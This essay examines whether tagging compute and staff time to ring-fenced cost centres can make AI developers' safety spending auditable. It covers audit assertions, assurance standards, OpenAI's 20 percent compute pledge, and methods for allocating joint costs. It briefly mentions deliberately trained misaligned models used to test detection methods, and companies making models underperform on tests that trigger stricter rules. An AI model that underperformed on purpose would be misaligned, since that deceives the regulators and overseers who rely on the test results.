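# Ring-fenced cost centres for AI safety work: can tagging compute and staff time make safety spending auditable?

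## How cost centres work and what an auditor checks

AI safety work is research and testing meant to keep AI systems from causing harm, such as probing a model for dangerous abilities or training it to refuse to help with an attack. Companies that build AI models often state how much staff, money or compute they devote to this work. Compute is the processing capacity used to train, test and run models, and engineers usually count it in chip-hours (one chip running for one hour). In 2023, for example, OpenAI pledged 20 percent of its compute to safety work. Outsiders can rarely check such figures. One remedy, borrowed from ordinary accounting, is to give safety work its own cost centre, label every staff hour and compute job that belongs to it, and have an independent accountant examine the total.

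A cost centre is a unit in a company's accounts to which the company charges costs so that it can total them separately. OpenStax's *Describe the Types of Responsibility Centers*, a chapter of an accounting textbook, defines it as a unit whose manager is responsible for costs but not for revenue or profit. Under AccountingTools' *Cost center definition*, a cost centre can be as small as a single job position or machine, so an AI developer could open one for a research team or a cluster of chips.

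OpenStax gives the example of a shop's cleaning department that went $980, or 5.2 percent, over its December budget. The managers traced the excess to heavy snow and praised the department. They could at least see whether the floor was clean. OpenStax uses the term "discretionary cost center" for units whose costs bear no well-defined relation to what they deliver, and safety research fits that description. Its accounts can show that a team cost $10 million against a budget of $12 million, but however the spending is labelled, they cannot show whether any model became safer as a result.

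### From a timesheet to a total

A hypothetical research engineer works 40 hours in a week. She spends 24 of them building a test of whether a model will deceive its users, 10 speeding up the software that trains the company's next model, and 6 in staff meetings. She also runs the test on 64 chips for 10 hours, which uses 640 chip-hours. The company values her time at $150 an hour and each chip-hour at $2. Her week produces four entries.

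| Record | Quantity | Tag | Cost | Destination |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Timesheet, deception test | 24 hours | SAFE-2.1 | $3,600 | Safety cost centre |
| Timesheet, training software | 10 hours | MODEL-4.3 | $1,500 | Model development cost centre |
| Timesheet, staff meetings | 6 hours | GENERAL-1 | $900 | Overhead |
| Job log, deception test | 640 chip-hours | SAFE-2.1 | $1,280 | Safety cost centre |

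A tag, or charge code, is a label on a timesheet entry, invoice or compute job that identifies the project to charge. The engineer picks the tags on her timesheet herself. She also enters a tag when she submits the compute job, and the scheduler (the program that queues work on the chips) can log that tag with her name, the number of chips and the start and end times. At the end of the month, the accounting software adds up every entry tagged SAFE-2.1. Her week contributes $4,880 to the safety cost centre.

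The "2.1" is a position in a work breakdown structure (WBS), a division of a project into nested tasks, each with its own charge code. Branch 2 might hold all testing for dangerous behaviour, with deception at 2.1 and help with weapons at 2.2. NASA runs its projects this way. Its *WBS Handbook* requires the structure to cover all of a project's work and the codes to match the agency's financial accounts down to the seventh level. Costs then add up from the bottom, with no piece of work appearing in two places. NASA's *Earned Value Management Reference Guide for Project-Control Account Managers* (2021) adds rules for the codes. Business staff open a new charge number only with a responsible manager's approval, no number may serve two elements of the same project, and a manager decides beforehand which kinds of cost (labour, purchases, travel) can be charged to each number.

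NASA also keeps a dictionary that defines every element, which is probably the part most worth copying. The entry for "Safety and Mission Assurance", a standard element for space missions, includes work such as reviewing and verifying the practices meant to make a spacecraft last its intended lifetime. It excludes assurance work directed at partners and subcontractors, other than oversight. The same format would work for AI safety. An entry for SAFE-2.1 could include building and running deception tests and exclude training the model under test. No one at NASA can delete a code once it is in the agency's central register, so a later reader can still find the categories that a project has abandoned.

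NASA warns managers not to open fine-grained cost codes too early, because teams then have to realign their work once the requirements become clear, and the accounting system often prevents them from moving the costs. AI research would frequently have this problem. For example, a set of deception tests may begin as safety work and three months later become training material for a commercial product.

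### Costs that do not belong to one project

The 640 chip-hours in the example are a direct cost, meaning the company can trace them to one project. The salaries of the technicians who keep the cluster running are an indirect cost, or overhead, because the technicians serve many projects. The company divides overhead among projects using a formula based on a quantity called the allocation base. If the base is chip-hours and safety jobs used 8 percent of them, the safety cost centre is charged 8 percent of the technicians' pay.

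A joint cost is the cost of one activity that produces two results at once. Developers commonly train a model on human ratings of its answers, and the same training run can teach it both to refuse dangerous requests and to follow ordinary instructions better. Chip-hours roughly measure how much each team relied on the technicians, but no log could record what fraction of this training run was safety work, because every chip-hour produced both results. Under a rule like NASA's, the company would have to count the whole run as safety spending or none of it. Otherwise it has to choose a percentage, and that choice can change the safety total substantially without anyone falsifying a record.

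### Labels and ring-fences

A tag records where money or compute went, while a ring-fence is a rule that money or compute set aside for one purpose may not be used for another.

Suppose a developer sets aside 1 million chip-hours for safety in one quarter. The safety teams use 600,000, and a product team short of chips takes the other 400,000 under its own tag. The ledger accurately shows 600,000 chip-hours for safety. Under a ring-fence, the scheduler would have blocked the product team's jobs, and the 400,000 chip-hours would have waited for safety work or gone unused. Idle chips are expensive, so managers will feel pressure to waive the rule in a busy month. An auditor checking a ring-fence therefore needs records of how much the company set aside and when, who may release it, and every release. Tagging alone does not produce these records.

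The ring-fence still depends on accurate tags. If a product team can get its jobs through by entering the tag SAFE-2.1, the ring-fence excludes only teams that tag their work honestly.

### The five questions

Auditors break the claim that accounts are right into smaller claims, called assertions, and look for evidence on each. ACCA, the Association of Chartered Certified Accountants, explains the international list of assertions to its exam candidates. *AS 1105*, the evidence standard of the PCAOB, which regulates company auditors in the US, contains a shorter list. Four of the five questions that an outsider must settle about safety spending have close counterparts in these lists.

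To test completeness, the auditor checks whether the company has recorded everything it should have. The auditor starts outside the ledger, with payroll, hardware inventories and the invoices of cloud providers (companies that rent out computing capacity), and confirms that each item appears in the ledger. A developer has a motive to leave out non-safety work, because developers often report safety figures as a share of the total. For example, a developer that uses 100,000 of its 1 million chip-hours for safety has a safety share of 10 percent. If it leaves 200,000 of those chip-hours unrecorded, all of them product training on a rented cluster, the share rises to 12.5 percent.

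To test occurrence, the auditor checks whether the recorded hours and chip-hours were really used. As ACCA stresses, this test goes in the opposite direction, from an entry in the ledger back to the underlying documents. For the $1,280 entry, those would be the job log, the cloud provider's usage record and the files the test produced. The log should also distinguish chips in use from chips that a team reserved but left idle.

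Compute is easier to check than staff time. The PCAOB allows auditors to examine every item in a population when they can automate the procedure, so an auditor could match a whole year of jobs against usage records instead of sampling them. Because the company produces the log, the auditor also has to test its accuracy and completeness or the controls over it, including who can change a tag after a job has finished. A timesheet records what an engineer says she did. The PCAOB does not regard inquiry of company staff as sufficient evidence by itself, so the auditor would compare the 24 hours she recorded with her calendar, the code she wrote and the jobs she submitted that week.

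The auditor then checks classification, which here means whether the spending was on safety work. In ordinary accounts this check is simple. ACCA's example is making sure that nobody has posted raw materials to repairs and maintenance, and raw materials are easier to recognise than safety work. A closer precedent on the same list is research spending, which a company may class as "development" only if it meets the criteria in IAS 38, an international accounting standard. Auditors can already check this disputed distinction within research budgets because the criteria are written down. For safety work, the evidence would be the written definition of each tag, the project's proposal and results, and a specialist's reading of a sample of projects.

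Allocation is how the company divided shared costs. The auditor obtains the formula, recalculates the split and checks whether the company has changed its method since the previous year. Recalculating shows whether the arithmetic is right, but it takes judgement to decide whether chip-hours are a fairer base than staff numbers and what percentage of a joint cost to count as safety spending.

Additionality, the question of whether labelled spending raised the total or replaced spending that would have happened anyway, is missing from both lists. A company can move 20 existing safety researchers into a new cost centre and report a complete, correctly classified total without adding any safety spending. The useful evidence is spending in earlier years under the same definitions, together with budgets that managers approved before they made the commitment. Even good records leave room for dispute.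 If safety spending rises from $40 million to $50 million while the company doubles in size, it grows in dollars but shrinks relative to the company. An auditor can verify those figures but can't look up what the company would have spent without the commitment.

### What an accountant can sign

In an assurance engagement, an independent accountant examines a statement against stated criteria and gives a written conclusion. *ISAE 3000 (Revised)* (2013), issued by the International Auditing and Assurance Standards Board (IAASB), sets the general rules for subjects other than historical financial information. It covers a statement in chip-hours or staff hours. A dollar total drawn from the accounts might instead count as historical financial information, for which the IAASB has separate audit and review standards.

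The accountant can offer two levels of assurance. Reasonable assurance requires enough work to reduce the risk of a wrong conclusion to an acceptably low level. It ends in a positive opinion, for instance that the developer has stated its safety chip-hours correctly in all important respects. Limited assurance leaves a higher risk and ends in a weaker statement that nothing has come to the accountant's attention to suggest that the figure is materially wrong. For reasonable assurance, the IAASB requires accountants to evaluate the relevant internal controls and find out whether the company has put them into practice. At an AI developer, that would mean checking that someone actually reviews the tags. For limited assurance, accountants need only consider the process that produced the figure and examine the places where an error is likely.

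Agreed-upon procedures are a different service, in which the accountant gives no opinion. Under the IAASB's *ISRS 4400 (Revised)* (2020), the accountant and the client agree on a list of checks, and the accountant carries them out and reports the facts. One check might be to take the 200 largest jobs tagged SAFE-2.1, compare the chip-hours in the log with the cloud provider's invoice and list every difference. The IAASB's examples include checking whether spending claimed from a funding programme was eligible, which is similar to checking safety spending. Readers draw their own conclusions, and they should look at who chose the checks, because the accountant vouches for the findings but not for the choice of procedures. The IAASB also notes that the international ethics code for accountants does not require independence for this kind of work, although a law or contract may.

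An auditor's work depends on terms fixed in advance. For agreed-upon procedures, the terms are the checks themselves, worded so that they can't be interpreted in different ways. "Confirm that the job has the tag SAFE-2.1" meets that condition, but "Confirm that the job was safety work" does not. For assurance, the IAASB asks for criteria that are relevant, complete, reliable, neutral and understandable, where "reliable" means that different accountants applying them in similar circumstances would reach reasonably consistent results. Safety work has no such agreed criteria. Two developers could disagree in good faith about whether to count the training run on human ratings, or the cost of guarding a model against theft. The IAASB does not seem to be preparing a standard either. The March update to its *Summary Work Plan for 2024-2027* (2026) lists only information gathering on further specialised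 kinds of assurance, and no project on AI spending.

A developer could write its own definition of safety spending. The IAASB permits criteria made for a single engagement if the intended readers can see them and the result is not misleading. The accountant's signature would then mean that the figure follows the developer's definition, which is useful but narrower than most readers would assume. Alternatively, the accountant could report only on the part that has suitable criteria, such as the chip-hours under a given tag, and state plainly that the report does not cover the rest. If no part has suitable criteria, the accountant must decline the assurance engagement unless the law requires it.

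Even with a good definition, an accountant can seldom judge whether a particular experiment meets it, and would need to bring in an AI researcher. The accountant must then assess the researcher's competence and objectivity, and ask about interests and relationships that might threaten that objectivity. Amendments from the IAASB (2026) on the use of outside experts apply to assurance engagements that begin on or after 15 December 2026. The IAASB's *Basis for Conclusions* (2026) connects them to new ethics rules on how accountants evaluate such experts. In AI safety, objectivity may be harder to establish than competence, since many of the people able to classify a developer's research have worked for a developer or would like to.

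## OpenAI's 2023 pledge of 20 percent of its compute

OpenAI made its compute pledge on 5 July 2023 in *Introducing Superalignment*, which announced a new research team led by Ilya Sutskever, a co-founder and chief scientist, and Jan Leike, head of alignment. Alignment is the work of making AI systems follow human intentions. The team had four years to solve that problem for superintelligence, meaning AI much smarter than people. OpenAI believed such AI could arrive before the end of the decade.

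Compute was central to the plan. OpenAI argued that existing methods rely on human supervision, and that people would not be able to supervise AI systems much smarter than themselves. The team therefore planned to build an automated researcher, roughly as capable as a human one, and use vast amounts of compute to scale up its work. The team also planned to train misaligned models on purpose to check whether its tests caught them.

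OpenAI worded the pledge in two ways. In the opening paragraph, just after introducing the new team, it said it was "dedicating 20% of the compute we've secured to date to this effort". Later it pledged the same share "over the next four years" to solving superintelligence alignment, work to which it expected many teams to contribute. A reader of the first sentence would probably assume the compute was for the new team, but the second would also allow other teams to use it. OpenAI also said the new team's work was in addition to its existing work on the safety of current models, misuse, disinformation and bias.

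Descriptions of the pledge soon omitted the qualifier "secured to date". Leike himself wrote on Twitter that "20% of compute is not a small amount", according to AIwire's *OpenAI Launches Alignment Initiative Aimed at Mitigating 'Superintelligent' AI* (2023). The South China Morning Post described the pledge as a fifth of the compute OpenAI "has secured over the next four years", which can be read as including chips the company had not yet bought.

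### What the team received

OpenAI disbanded the team in May 2024, ten months after announcing it and just after Sutskever and Leike had resigned. Within days, Kahn (2024) reported in the Fortune article *OpenAI promised 20% of its computing power* that the team had never received anything close to a fifth of the compute OpenAI had secured by July 2023. His sources were half a dozen people familiar with the team's work, who spoke anonymously because they feared losing their jobs or their equity. At the time, OpenAI required departing employees to sign agreements that let it take back their equity if they criticised it.

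According to these sources, the team's compute came from the same budget as everyone else's, which the company reassessed every quarter. Between budget meetings, researchers could request extra chips, called "flex" compute internally. OpenAI's leadership routinely refused the team's requests. Bob McGrew, the vice president of research, relayed the refusals, and Mira Murati, the chief technology officer, was among those involved in the decisions. McGrew, Murati and OpenAI did not respond to Kahn.

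Kahn's anonymous sources may have had grievances, and Kahn had no company records to check their account against. But Leike wrote publicly that his team had sometimes been "struggling for compute". The sources disagreed mainly about when the shortage began. Five said it got worse after November 2023, when Sutskever voted to fire Sam Altman, the chief executive, and Altman returned within days. Another said it went back to the team's first months. Several also said that Sutskever had been the only person on the team with enough influence to get it compute. That suggests OpenAI had not ring-fenced the compute, because a team with reserved chips wouldn't need someone influential to secure them.

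In July 2024 five U.S. senators wrote to Altman to ask whether OpenAI would honour its commitment to dedicate 20 percent of its computing resources to AI safety research and, if not, what percentage it was dedicating (U.S. Senate, 2024). They left out the pledge's limit to compute "secured to date" and its four-year period, and they referred to AI safety in general instead of superintelligence alignment.

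Jason Kwon, OpenAI's chief strategy officer, replied that the company had committed at least 20 percent of the compute it had secured, over a multi-year period. He wrote that the commitment had always covered safety efforts across the company rather than one team, and that OpenAI was still upholding it. In his answer on compute, he did not say how much had been used. NDTV reported the reply as a promise of 20 percent of OpenAI's computing resources, so the limit to compute the company had secured was again left out.

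Kwon had good reason to say that the pledge wasn't limited to one team, since OpenAI had written in 2023 that many teams would contribute. He had less support for extending it to all safety work, because OpenAI's 2023 announcement dedicated the compute to superintelligence alignment and listed the company's other safety work separately.

In April 2026 the New Yorker published Ronan Farrow and Andrew Marantz's investigation of OpenAI, which Semafor's *New Yorker investigation raises questions over Sam Altman's trustworthiness* (2026) covered the same day. According to Tech Brew's summary, the team had received around 1 to 2 percent of OpenAI's computing power, on the company's oldest hardware. When the magazine asked to speak with researchers working on existential safety (preventing human extinction or a permanent loss of human control), an OpenAI representative answered, "That's not, like,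 a thing." Altman told the magazine that OpenAI would still run "safety projects, or at least safety-adjacent projects", but neither remark addressed the team's compute.

### Three readings of 20 percent

One of Kahn's sources said the team never learned how OpenAI meant to calculate the share. It could have been 20 percent each year for four years, 5 percent a year, or 1 or 2 percent a year for three years with the bulk in the fourth.

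A hypothetical example shows how much this affects the compute that safety work receives. Suppose a developer has 100 units of compute in the first year of such a pledge, where a unit might be a million chip-hours. Its capacity then triples every year, to 300, 900 and 2,700 units. The table gives the units for safety work, with the percentage of that year's capacity in brackets.

| Reading of the pledge | Year 1 | Year 2 | Year 3 | Year 4 | Total |
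|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 20 units, spread over four years | 5 (5%) | 5 (1.7%) | 5 (0.6%) | 5 (0.2%) | 20 |
| 20 units every year | 20 (20%) | 20 (6.7%) | 20 (2.2%) | 20 (0.7%) | 80 |
| A fifth of all current capacity | 20 (20%) | 60 (20%) | 180 (20%) | 540 (20%) | 800 |

In the top row, the developer sets a fixed budget equal to a fifth of its first-year chip-hours and spends it slowly. In the middle row, it sets aside a fifth of the chips it has on the day of the pledge and keeps them running for safety work throughout. The bottom row shows what many people seem to have understood the pledge to mean, and there safety work gets 40 times as much compute as in the top row.

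OpenAI's wording excludes the bottom row but fits either of the others. The word "secured" complicates this further, because it can cover chips that a company has contracted for but not yet received. If the invented developer had already contracted for all 300 units of year two, its base on the day of the pledge would be 400 units, and a fifth would be 80.

The share wouldn't be large either if the developer left most of the compute to the end. If it releases 1 unit in each of the first three years and the remaining 17 in the fourth, those 17 units are 0.6 percent of the compute it has by then.

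It is therefore hard to say whether OpenAI broke its promise. If the company meant a fifth of its July 2023 chips, available from the start, Kahn's sources describe a clear breach. If it meant a fixed budget spread evenly, the team was due only about 4 of the 20 units in its ten months. Whether the New Yorker's figure of 1 to 2 percent falls short of even that depends on the base. It is below the 5 percent that an even spread gives in year one. But if capacity grew smoothly from a rate of 100 units a year to 300 over the first year, it would reach about 250 after ten months, and 2 percent of that is about 5 units a year, the same pace as the even spread.

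The reports are good evidence that the team got far less compute than the announcement led people to expect. They can't show whether OpenAI has kept the pledge as literally worded, because the four years run until July 2027 and other teams' work may count toward the 20 percent.

### What a safety cost centre would have settled

If OpenAI had opened a cost centre for the team in July 2023 and tagged the team's computing jobs, an auditor could have added up its chip-hours in May 2024 and checked the total against the cloud provider's usage records. If OpenAI had then let the auditor publish the total, people would not have had to risk their equity to give a reporter a rough estimate.

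The log would have to record the type of chip as well as the hours. If a new chip does as much work in an hour as three old ones, 3,000 chip-hours on the old hardware equal 1,000 on the new. A total in chip-hours wouldn't show how much of the work ran on the oldest hardware, the issue the New Yorker raised, so the company would have to publish a conversion rate between chip types.

A cost ledger contains only what a team used, so it would leave out refused requests. Low usage could mean that managers turned the team down, or that its roughly 25 researchers had no more experiments ready to run. To tell which, an auditor would need a register of requests showing the date, the amount, the decision and who made it. OpenAI must have had some record of this kind, at least in emails and messages, but tags on compute jobs would not capture it.

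Even a perfect total would not settle the argument about the pledge. Suppose the ledger showed that the team used 1.5 units in year one. That is 1.5 percent of the year's capacity, 7.5 percent of a 20-unit pledge and 30 percent of the year's instalment under the even spread. A critic and a company spokesman could cite different percentages from the same audited record, and both would be correct.

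Someone would also have had to record the denominator in July 2023, in a dated inventory of chips and contracts. Reconstructing it in 2027 would be possible, but the result would be much easier to dispute.

Which teams count may matter most. In August 2026 OpenAI introduced a monitoring system for its riskiest work that adds about 20 percent to the compute used by whatever it covers (Constantin, 2026, *OpenAI's safety monitoring adds about 20% compute overhead*). This figure has a different base from the pledge's 20 percent and is unrelated to it. Still, monitoring is arguably a safety effort in Kwon's broad sense. In the invented example, monitoring 100 of the 2,700 units in year four would use 20 units. The developer could then declare the smallest version of its pledge fulfilled without doing any research on superintelligence.

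To make a pledge easier to audit, a company could promise to use at least 20 million chip-hours, converted to a named model of chip, on jobs with three listed tags by 30 June 2027, including at least 4 million in each year. This would set the period, the eligible work and an amount that wouldn't change as the company's capacity grew. The tags would still need written definitions, and someone would have to check that jobs matched them.

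More recent disclosures need the same care. Anthropic, a rival developer, has published its own figures in *Measurements for understanding the pace of AI development inside frontier labs*. In *Pacing AI via Compute Reallocation*, Larsen and Dean (2026) call for an independent auditor to verify regular reports of compute use.

### Minimum shares that others have proposed

Researchers and campaigners have proposed other targets, most of them higher than OpenAI's. In *Managing extreme AI risks amid rapid progress* (2023, published in Science in May 2024), Bengio, Hinton and colleagues called on major technology companies and public funders to spend at least one-third of their AI research and development budgets on safety and ethical use. Their broad list of eligible work includes overseeing systems more capable than their supervisors, understanding how models work internally, reducing bias,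 testing for dangerous abilities and building defences against misuse.

This target is a share of the research budget, so an auditor would first need a definition of that budget. Suppose a developer spends $6 billion on research and $4 billion on serving customers. The target would require it to spend $2 billion on safety, which is a third of its research budget and 20 percent of its total spending. If it reclassifies a $3 billion training run as production, its research budget falls to $3 billion and its safety obligation falls to $1 billion.

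The target also requires at least three categories of research. Bengio and colleagues describe spending a third of the budget on safety as comparable to what companies spend on making AI more capable, which is possible only if about another third goes to neither purpose. If the ledger had only two categories, a developer that met the minimum exactly would spend twice as much on capability as on safety.

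Some of the eligible work is also commercially valuable, such as making models behave reliably in unfamiliar situations. Bengio and colleagues note that some aspects of this reliability improve as models get larger, so a developer might try to charge part of an ordinary training run to safety. An auditor would have some grounds for objecting, because Bengio and colleagues also write that training bigger models will not by itself solve the problems on their list.

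The LessWrong forum post *We need commitments for 25% compute for safety by 205 ECI points* (ptd, November 2026) asks companies to devote a quarter of their compute to safety by the time models score 205 on the Epoch Capabilities Index (ECI), a single scale of model ability. The share would rise after that. The 25 percent is the midpoint of the 20 to 30 percent range that ptd gives for safety's share of the capital cost of nuclear plants.

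The threshold comes from comparing two disasters. ptd estimates that Chernobyl caused $700 billion in damage and that the worst AI attack so far caused $3 billion to $6 billion. The strongest public model at the time of that attack scored 169. ptd assumes that danger doubles with every 5 points. The 36 points from 169 to 205 are about seven doublings, which would raise the damage to between $440 billion and $880 billion. ptd calls the assumption heavily simplified and inaccurate, and the result is best read as a rough argument for acting before a Chernobyl-sized accident.

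To audit such a commitment, someone would have to decide whether an unreleased model's score counts, who runs the tests and how soon after crossing 205 a company must comply. They would also have to decide whether a developer's quarter is measured against all its compute or only its research compute. The nuclear comparison does not settle this, because it concerns the cost of building a plant. Companies would also have a reason to keep their scores down. The AI Futures Project's *How to pace the US frontier*, a set of proposals from a forecasting group in the summer of 2026, warns that companies might deliberately make models underperform in tests that trigger stricter rules.

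The AI Futures Project proposes its own minimum, also 25 percent, alongside 70 percent for serving customers. It expects regulators to find it very hard to tell safety research from capability research, so its auditors would mainly check whether the company had published the code and results. Because the results would be public, a company that used this compute to improve its models would pay the full cost and share the benefit with every competitor. The group would start the minimum at about 5 percent, low enough to do little harm if all of it went to capability work, and raise it once the arrangement seemed to be producing safety research.

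An accountant can check whether a company published its research far more easily than why the company did it. The rules would need to define total compute, what a company must publish and which exceptions it may claim, for instance for code that reveals a model's design. The AI Futures Project concedes that companies might keep their best models and code out of the experiments to avoid publishing them, which would make the research less useful. A company could also meet the minimum by running worthless experiments that it doesn't mind publishing.

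Setting a minimum share only for safety also leaves open which other use loses compute. Gan (2026), in *Safety Research and the Allocation of Frontier Compute*, compares taking it from customers with taking it from capability research. Only the second delays new capabilities, which gives safety knowledge more time to build up but makes customers wait longer for better models. In Gan's baseline, moving compute from customers to safety cuts the probability of catastrophe from 75 to 51 percent, or from 25 to 14 percent if the starting risk is lower. These results are not forecasts. They depend on the model's assumptions and on safety research getting much of its extra compute early, whereas OpenAI's wording would let a company leave most of it to the fourth year.

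## One invented ledger under different allocation rules

Even with perfectly accurate tags, a developer has to choose an allocation rule before it can state what share of its spending goes to safety. In this section's invented ledger, a developer spends $1,000 million on research in one year: $600 million on compute, $250 million on staff and $150 million on overhead, such as the cluster technicians and the finance office. Its engineers tag every compute job and staff hour as safety, capability or joint (work that serves both, such as training on human ratings).

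| $ million | Safety | Capability | Joint | Total |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Compute | 30 | 450 | 120 | 600 |
| Staff | 50 | 150 | 50 | 250 |
| Overhead | – | – | – | 150 |
| Total | – | – | – | 1,000 |

Safety accounts for 5 percent of compute (30 of 600) but 20 percent of staff cost (50 of 250), because safety work in this example needs many people and relatively few chips. The developer could truthfully publish either figure.

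### Safety's share of all research cost

To combine compute and staff in one figure, the developer must decide whether to count joint work as safety and whether to allocate overhead in proportion to compute or to staff cost. Where the table excludes joint work from the safety total, the $1,000 million still includes the cost of that work.

| Rule | Direct safety cost ($m) | Overhead for safety ($m) | Safety total ($m) | Share of research cost | Share with $1,000m of customer costs added |
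|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Joint excluded, overhead by compute | 30 + 50 = 80 | 150 × 30/600 = 7.5 | 87.5 | 8.75% | 4.4% |
| Joint excluded, overhead by staff cost | 30 + 50 = 80 | 150 × 50/250 = 30 | 110 | 11% | 5.5% |
| Joint counted as safety, overhead by compute | 30 + 120 + 50 + 50 = 250 | 150 × 150/600 = 37.5 | 287.5 | 28.75% | 14.4% |
| Joint counted as safety, overhead by staff cost | 30 + 120 + 50 + 50 = 250 | 150 × 100/250 = 60 | 310 | 31% | 15.5% |

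The treatment of joint work changes safety's share by 20 percentage points, and the choice of overhead base changes it by a little over 2. Both bases are reasonable, because the technicians' pay plausibly follows compute, while the cost of the finance office follows staff more closely. The developer could also split the overhead into two pools, say $90 million allocated by compute and $60 million by staff cost. Safety would bear $4.5 million of the first and $12 million of the second, and its share with joint work excluded would be 9.65 percent.

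Accounting standards allow all of these allocation rules. According to *Allocation of indirect costs*, a review by the economics consultancy Oxera, the international standard on inventories requires a "rational and consistent basis". The US government negotiates overhead rates in advance for its research contracts, but a developer that reports its own safety share doesn't have to negotiate its allocation rule with anyone.

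The last column of the table adds $1,000 million that the developer spends on serving customers. Every share halves, although the safety work is the same. The column assumes that the customer business has its own overhead. If that business shares the $150 million of overhead instead, and $900 million of its cost is compute, safety accounts for 2 percent of the larger compute base (30 of 1,500). Safety's overhead then falls to $3 million, and the share in the first row falls to 4.15 percent.

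Shares of compute depend on the denominator too. In Gan's reference case, customers use 45 percent of a developer's compute, and safety gets 5 percent of the total but 9.1 percent of research compute. Gan quotes Anthropic as calling its computing capacity "a single, fungible pool", which the company divides between customers, internal use, research and the development of new models. An auditor therefore couldn't tell from the hardware which compute counts as research and would have to rely on the tags.

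### Dividing a joint training run

Suppose the $120 million of joint compute pays for a single training run. A run for the safety result alone would have cost $70 million, and a run for the capability result alone would have cost $100 million. The developer saves $50 million by combining them, because two separate runs would repeat much of the same computation.

If the capability run was going ahead anyway, safety cost the $20 million it added, which is its incremental cost. If the safety run came first, safety cost $70 million, its stand-alone cost, and capability added the other $50 million. Both accounts fit the same $120 million run. Callen (1977), in *Financial Cost Allocations*, found the same problem with two investment projects and pointed out that the result depends on an arbitrary choice of which comes first.

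The Shapley value avoids that choice by averaging over both orders. Safety's share is half of 70 plus half of 20, or $45 million, and capability's is half of 100 plus half of 50, or $75 million. The two add up to $120 million. Lloyd Shapley published the method in 1953 as part of game theory, and Shubik proposed in 1962 that firms use it to assign costs internally (Shubik, 1984, *The Cooperative Form, the Value and the Allocation of Joint Costs*).

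Other rules give other answers.

| Way of dividing the $120 million | Safety ($m) | Capability ($m) |
|---|---|---|
| In proportion to each purpose's own compute (30 to 450) | 7.5 | 112.5 |
| Capability first, safety pays its incremental cost | 20 | 100 |
| Shapley value | 45 | 75 |
| In proportion to stand-alone costs (70 to 100) | 49.4 | 70.6 |
| Equal halves | 60 | 60 |
| Safety first, safety pays its stand-alone cost | 70 | 50 |

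Economists have a test that rules out some of these. Oxera describes incremental cost as a floor and stand-alone cost as a ceiling for what a product should bear. A product charged less than the floor is being subsidised by something else, while one charged more than the ceiling pays more than it would have alone. Towns that share a waterworks need similar limits, because a town charged more than its stand-alone cost would do better to build its own. *Cost Allocation in Water Resources Development* (Young, Okada and Hashimoto, 1982) compared several ways of dividing such costs, including simple proportions and the Shapley value.

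The first row fails this test because it charges safety less than the $20 million the safety result added, and charges capability more than a run of its own would have cost. But it is the easiest rule to apply, because the job log already contains the 30 and the 450. Rutherford (1979) found the same problem with head-office costs in *Financial disclosure for diversified operations*, a doctoral thesis on how companies should report separate lines of business. In his example, the defensible charge to one division lay between 12 and 15, but dividing the costs in proportion to direct cost produced 10.8. Counting none or all of the training run as safety also fails, because 0 and 120 lie outside the range of 20 to 70. All four shares in the earlier table therefore rest on splits that fail this test.

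Market prices can't help much in allocating joint costs to safety, because a model's refusal to help with an attack has no separate price. By contrast, for the joint cost of an oil well that also produces gas, Oxera suggests looking at the prices or margins of the two products.

The choice should probably depend on what a reader wants to know. Someone checking a promise to spend more on safety would want the $20 million figure, because the company spent that much on the safety result beyond the cost of a run it would have done anyway. Someone planning a public laboratory to do only the safety work would want the $70 million figure. Oxera similarly holds that no method of allocating indirect costs is right or wrong except in relation to a purpose.

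### Can anyone verify a split?

The accounting theorist Arthur L. Thomas argued, in two studies for the American Accounting Association in 1969 and 1974, that evidence cannot settle questions like this one. His main example was depreciation, which spreads the cost of an asset such as a machine over the years of its use. As Rutherford explains, Thomas set three requirements for an allocation: the parts must add up to the total, the method must give only one answer, and its user must be able to defend it against every alternative.

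The Shapley split meets the first two requirements. Thomas would say it fails the third, because someone who prefers equal halves also has a rationale. Rutherford stresses that accountants can usually defend a method, and that their trouble is having too many defensible ones. Thomas blamed interaction, meaning that inputs produce a different total together than they would separately. He called the resulting allocations incorrigible, or "impossible to verify or falsify".

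The training run illustrates his point. The job log would contain the same chips, hours and $120 million whether safety's share was set at $20 million, $45 million or $70 million. An auditor could recalculate the $45 million but would have no record to check it against. Better data would not help either. Even if the developer carried out both separate runs as an experiment and confirmed that they cost exactly $70 million and $100 million, the results would not show how to divide the $50 million saving.

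Callen thought Thomas was too pessimistic. He listed three conditions that an allocation should satisfy: a project that does not interact with the rest of the firm should bear only its own costs, two projects that do not interact with each other should together bear the sum of their separate shares, and projects with identical costs and revenues should receive identical shares. Only the Shapley value satisfies all three. If the accounting profession accepted these conditions, there would be one correct answer, and an auditor could check whether a company had reached it.

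This answers the complaint that every method is as good as any other. But the company still has to decide how many purposes the run has, because Callen's conditions do not specify the number. Suppose it splits capability into coding and reasoning, each of which would have needed the same $100 million run, alone or together. With three purposes, safety comes first in a third of the possible orders and is charged $70 million. In the rest it is charged $20 million. Its share falls from $45 million to $36.7 million, although nothing about the run has changed. Splitting safety instead of capability, on the same terms, raises safety's combined share to $53.3 million. The company would also need cost estimates for every combination of purposes. Oxera notes these heavy information demands and describes confirmed uses of the Shapley value in regulatory decisions as rare, with the French postal regulator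 as one example.

In a 1976 reply to Thomas, Leonard Eckel accepted that arbitrary allocations are a problem but denied that accountants must therefore stop allocating. They could instead redefine what they measure so that only one method fits the definition. A developer would then stop claiming that "11 percent of our spending is on safety" and report a safety share under a stated rule, which an auditor can verify. The rule here would exclude joint work and divide overhead in proportion to staff cost. Thomas himself had acknowledged in 1971 that an arbitrary allocation may be highly useful for a specific purpose.

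One such purpose is comparison over time. Suppose the developer moves $20 million of compute from capability to safety the next year and changes nothing else. The four shares of research cost become 11.25, 13, 31.25 and 33 percent. The shares still differ as widely as before, but each has risen by 2 or 2.5 points, so a reader could conclude from any of them that safety's share grew.

The comparison depends on the developer keeping the same allocation rule and way of working. If it switches from allocating overhead by compute to allocating it by staff cost, the first share rises from 8.75 to 11 percent with no change in the work. It can correct for this by recalculating earlier years under the new rule. A change in the mix of work is harder to correct for. If the developer moves $20 million of separate safety tests into joint runs, its share falls to 6.25 percent with joint work excluded and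 stays at 28.75 percent with joint work counted. Rutherford seems right that publishing the rule informs readers about the allocation but leaves the figures that depend on it just as arbitrary.

Managers can also change their work to suit a published rule. Young (1985), in *Producer Incentives in Cost Allocation*, observed that any method of sharing costs can give them a reason to do so. If the rule counts all joint work as safety, a manager could add $1 million of safety training to a $100 million capability run and report $101 million of safety spending. If the rule excludes joint work, the developer could report $70 million more in safety spending by doing the two runs separately, at an extra cost of $50 million. Charging safety its incremental cost avoids both results, provided that someone honest estimates the cost of the capability-only run.

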